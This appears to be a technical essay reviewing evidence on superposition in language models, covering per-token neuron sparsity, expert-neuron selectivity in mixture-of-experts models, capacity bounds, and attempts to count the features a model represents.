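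### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges and colleagues found that one model could do without 92% of its activations with a 2.9% rise in loss. inneratom-ai tested whether other models could too, and published the results in their first post on the forum LessWrong. They used 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them ordinary (dense) models and six mixtures of experts. For each model, they found how many of the strongest activations they had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

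In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The share fell with size in the other three dense families too. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose in every family:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
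| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 62 layers of 21,504. The number of neurons needed per layer therefore rose sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600, while the residual stream's width grew more than eightfold.

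The fixed budget is also stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the permitted rises are 0.087 and 0.058. This would increase the number of neurons the larger model has to keep, even if the two were equally sparse by an absolute standard.

A more basic problem is that the number of active neurons doesn't show how many features they represent. Consider three possible layers of 1,000 neurons:

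| Arrangement | Features in the layer | Features active per token | Neurons per feature | Neurons active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Superposition | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | about 96 |
| Rotated features, no superposition | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first two layers are almost equally sparse, but one has ten times as many features as the other. The third is not sparse at all and has no superposition. The inneratom-ai results are therefore useful evidence about how much of a model one has to examine to explain a prediction, but they don't show whether larger models have more superposition.

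### Expert neurons and routing

Mixture-of-experts models can add neurons without using more of them on each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would show less superposition. Herbst, Wermter and Lee came close to testing this prediction in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They trained sparse probes on 12 dense and mixture-of-experts models to detect 58 features, including parts of speech and features of code and LaTeX.

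A single expert neuron often detected a feature almost as well as a larger group did, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. For example, it was greater in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter. Total size doesn't explain the advantage over dense models, since the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token.

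But Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already coarsely sorted those tokens. If a neuron responds to all numbers but its expert receives only dates and ordinary words, the neuron will look like a date detector. Sorting can also unbalance the test. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the feature, a probe that flags every token has an F1 of 0.95, so a high score would mean little unless the researchers rebalanced the examples. They also chose the best expert in the best layer for each feature, which gives models with many experts more chances to score well.

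The k-means check by inneratom-ai suggests that sorting has a large effect. inneratom-ai rated a neuron as more selective when its strongest activations fell on fewer distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective without the router's grouping.

The selectivity is still real, because the router is part of the model. If the router never sends other numbers to the expert, the neuron detects only dates. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of specialisation in mind when they made their prediction. The comparison with dense models is unfair, though, because their neurons received unsorted text. A fairer test would divide the text in the same way for both types of model.

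### Following the same features across widths

As models in these families grow, their token directions overlap less, more features become easy to detect with one neuron, and each token needs a smaller share of the neurons. These results are compatible with superposition at every size, but they don't measure the number of features per dimension. Dictionary sizes don't measure it either, because researchers choose them. It is still unknown whether larger language models have more or less superposition than smaller ones.

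A better test would compare the same pairs of features across models that differ only in width. If two unrelated features overlap because the model has more features than dimensions, their typical squared cosine should halve when the width doubles. But if they overlap because they share a simpler component, as "red triangle" and "red square" share "red", their cosine should stay about the same at any width. Measuring this in the middle layers of the 410M and 1.4B Pythia models would help distinguish superposition from composition, which the average overlap of output tokens cannot do.

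## Estimating how many features a model represents

Superposition requires more features than dimensions, so the most direct test would be to count a model's features, but nobody knows how to do that. Developers choose the number of dimensions in a layer, but nothing in a model lists its features, and researchers find only those that their methods can detect. After extracting millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues still had no estimate of the total number of features and weren't sure that a total was the right thing to ask for. Peng and colleagues assume in their theory that a definite list of features exists, but they treat its length as unknown and probably very large.

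Published figures range from thousands to trillions, mostly because they measure different things. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity. Four numbers are especially easy to confuse:

- how many directions fit into the space without much overlap
- how many features a given kind of reader could recover
- how many latents a dictionary found
- how many features the model represents and uses

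Superposition is a claim about how many features a model represents. The number of features that a given width allows can be as large for a model with random weights as for a trained one. The number of latents depends partly on the model and partly on the researcher's choices.

### How many directions fit

The number of directions a model can fit with only small overlaps grows exponentially with its width. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) set each model's tolerance for overlap at two standard deviations above the average cosine between its token embeddings. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the tolerance is 0.0645. Guha then optimised sets of up to 32,000 vectors to minimise their largest overlap, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

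This figure is very uncertain. It is over a thousand times larger than the largest set Guha tested, and a simpler version of the formula, which fits the same data almost as well, gives about 2.2 billion. The tolerance affects the estimate even more. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion.

Guha also argues that training packs directions much better than chance, because the model has 32,000 tokens and only a few hundred random directions would stay within the tolerance. But the tokens' directions don't all stay within it either. If their cosines follow a bell curve, about 2% of pairs exceed a tolerance set this way, compared with fewer than one in 50,000 pairs of random directions. The paper's other comparison treats the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as a limit on how many directions can fit, but the lemma only guarantees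 that at least a certain number do.

### How many features a reader could recover

Fitting the directions in isn't enough, because several features are active at once and their interference adds up. Suppose that at most k of n features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1, and that a linear readout may be wrong by at most ε. If no two directions have a cosine larger than ε/k, the total interference is at most ε. Random directions meet this condition once the width reaches about 4(k/ε)² ln n. With ε = 0.5, roughly what it takes to tell a fully active feature from an absent one, this gives:

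| Total features | Active at once | Width that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 44,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.2 million |

The width needed to read features linearly only doubles when the number of features grows from a million to a trillion, but it quadruples when the number active at once doubles. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg and colleagues proved that no linear reader can work with much less. For n features with k active at once, a fixed error and a sufficiently large n, the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(n/k). This holds even if the reader uses different vectors from those that represent the features, and adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each readout doesn't reduce the required width much. A width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough if the features are instead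 recovered by searching for the sparsest explanation.

The theorem applies to readouts that must succeed on every combination of k features, but failures on combinations that almost never occur do a model little harm. When 100 of 128,000 features are active, a simple threshold works tolerably in 4,096 dimensions, with about 90 false detections. Guaranteeing success on every combination by the method above would take almost two million dimensions.

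Capacity bounds are upper limits, under particular conditions, on how many features a model can represent. They can show that superposition is possible at a given width, but not that a model uses it.

### Checking a list of known concepts

One can estimate how incomplete a dictionary is by checking it against a list of concepts the model has learned. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept named in the phrase.

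Sonnet could name every London borough and tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents out of 33.6 million, but these covered only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then used a concept's frequency to estimate how large a dictionary would have to be to include it. A dictionary with n live latents had about an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in n tokens. If this pattern continues, a dictionary should need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

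Estimating the total number of features requires knowing how rare the model's rarest features are. Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 1,000 examples to learn a feature. Its rarest features would occur about once in 10 billion tokens, and a complete dictionary would need about 10 billion latents. If the model needs 100,000 examples, the dictionary would need only about 100 million latents. Nobody knows how many examples a model needs, and the number probably varies from feature to feature.

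Templeton and colleagues don't give a total number of features. They believe they found nowhere near all of them, even in the one layer they studied, and that they were quite likely short by orders of magnitude. They think finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

The missing boroughs are weaker evidence of missing features than they seem, because a model can identify a borough by combining several features. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The role of frequency is also ambiguous. They trained the dictionaries on text similar to the model's own training data, so a rare concept might lack a latent either because the dictionary missed its feature or because the model never formed one.

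Larger dictionaries also match more concepts by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with labelled properties of photographs. Even for untrained dictionaries, the matching score rose steadily as dictionary size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues' test is stricter, because a person had to find the concept in a written description, but running it on an untrained dictionary would show how much of the coverage is due to chance.

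The number of live latents mostly reflects the size of the dictionary. The GPT-4 dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had about 15 million live latents, close to the 12 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, but this does not mean that the two models have similar numbers of features. Peng and colleagues saw no sign that their embedding models were running out of features. They tested dictionaries on word beginnings, places and species, and the two largest, with 65,536 and 131,072 latents, recovered the most.

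### Weighting latents by their use

Counting every live latent equally gives a latent that was active once as much weight as one that is active all the time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead weight latents by how much they are used. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activation over a sample of text, the number of effective features is

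F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons or dimensions and treat a result above 1 as superposition.

They applied this to published dictionaries for Pythia-70M. In the MLP they call MLP 1, about 21,000 latents were active, and the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features. A figure caption gives 10,000 and describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio implies 512 neurons, but the layer has 2,048, and 512 is the width of its output. Both estimates exceed 2,048, but they seem to describe the layer's output to the residual stream, not its neurons.

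Some models show no superposition by this measure. In small transformers that sort a sequence or reverse it, Bereska and colleagues found 10 and 12 effective features, respectively. When they gave these models fewer dimensions, performance collapsed and the count never rose above the width. They suggest that the tasks use the same features on nearly every input, so the features can't share dimensions.

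The count still depends on the dictionary's training settings. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for a network with 64 neurons, the count levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept growing over the whole range they tested, probably because the dictionary was splitting single features into several. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not relying on the absolute numbers.

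A more basic problem is that rare features barely affect F. If a layer of 512 dimensions has 512 common features that share 99% of the activation equally, and 10,000 rare ones that share the remaining 1%, it represents 10,512 features, but F is only about 558. A low F therefore doesn't rule out superposition. Sixteen equally active latents for the coloured shapes would give F = 16 in eight dimensions without any superposition, so a high F isn't enough to establish it.

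### Counting groups of tokens

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, counted concepts without using a dictionary. They ran each token in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recorded only whether each coordinate of the residual stream was positive or negative. They then grouped tokens with similar sign patterns and counted each group that was more regular than chance as a concept. The neighbours of "France", for example, separated into names for its capital and names of other European countries.

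The number of concepts found in the residual streams of four models, with widths from 2,560 to 5,120, ranged from 81,006 (Mistral 7B) to 682,323 (Qwen 3.5-4B), or roughly 20 to 270 per dimension. But a concept here is a set of about twenty tokens, and a small number of properties can define a much larger number of sets. For example, twenty yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish a million kinds of token.

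The result also depends on when two groups count as the same. Nalagatla and colleagues merged two groups only if the tokens they shared made up at least 90% of the distinct tokens in both groups combined. Two groups of 20 tokens with 18 in common contain 22 distinct tokens, so they overlap by 82% and the method counts them as two concepts. The method also found 480,798 concepts in Gemma 3-4B's embedding matrix, before any layer had processed the tokens, compared with 422,645 in its residual stream. The totals therefore seem to reflect how finely one can sort the vocabulary more than how many features a model has computed.

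### Features that are not single directions

All these counts assume that a feature is a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities vary along curves in a model's activations and that some concepts span several dimensions. No one knows how common such features are.

The number of features a model represents depends on what counts as a feature. For example, some language models represent the months of the year as a circle, which lies in a plane. For the same model, one could count each month as a feature and conclude that there are six features per dimension, or count the time of year as a single two-dimensional feature and conclude that there is no superposition.

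A dictionary can also use many latents to represent a single curve. If it has a separate latent for each small stretch of the curve, each extra latent improves the reconstruction slightly and raises the count. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out when this would happen. A growing dictionary divides its new latents between common curves and rare features it hasn't yet learned. If extra latents on the common curves keep improving the reconstruction for long enough, most of the new latents will go to those curves, and the dictionary will grow without finding many new features.

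It is not yet known whether this happens in real language models, because it depends on the shapes of their features and how often each occurs. In the paper's experiments with artificial curves, dictionaries soon stopped benefiting from extra latents when the feature varied in strength as well as in position on the curve. If real features also vary this way, the problem may be small.

### How each problem changes the figures

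| Figure | Splitting and composites | Unused latents | Curved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million directions that fit in Llama 2 7B | No effect | No effect | Fewer features fit, since each needs several dimensions |
| 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet | Usually too high | Nearly three times higher if included | Too high if many latents cover one curve |
| A billion latents to find once-in-a-billion concepts | Too high as a count of features | Little effect, since only live latents count | Too high as a count of features |
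| 5,600 or 10,000 effective features in Pythia-70M | Too high | No effect | Too high |
| 81,006 to 682,323 token groups | Too high | Not applicable | Too high if groups divide up a curve |

The size of these errors is hard to judge. If every latent in Pythia-70M's dictionary split into three equally active ones, the number of effective features would triple. Counts can also be too low, mainly because dictionaries miss rare features, and Templeton and colleagues think this error is very large for Claude 3 Sonnet. The true total could therefore be far higher than 12 million, even if correcting for splitting would lower that count.

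### Whether any count exceeds the number of dimensions

Showing superposition doesn't require knowing the total number of features, only a lower bound above the number of dimensions. Dictionaries have far more latents than a model has dimensions. Even the lower figure for Pythia-70M is 11 times the width of its residual stream, and in other models, 10 to 18 latents per dimension recur across training runs. But these counts show that there are more features than dimensions only if enough of the latents are separate features. Apart from the trivial case of the vocabulary, no estimate of the number of features yet reliably exceeds the number of dimensions. Still, the true number could be lower than the number of dimensions only if the great majority of latents were duplicates or composites.

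A count that excluded composites would be more convincing. In the layer with four colours and four shapes, the direction for "red triangle" equals "red square" plus "blue triangle" minus "blue square". Removing latents that are simple sums and differences of the remaining ones would leave about half of the sixteen latents. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have such simple relationships, so this step would rarely remove a latent that isn't a composite. If a dictionary's recurring latents still greatly outnumbered the dimensions afterwards, composition would be a much less likely explanation for the excess.

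The evidence from counting is even weaker for neurons. In models with more than one layer, no count reliably shows that an MLP represents more features than it has neurons, and the VPD decomposition produced fewer live pieces than neurons.
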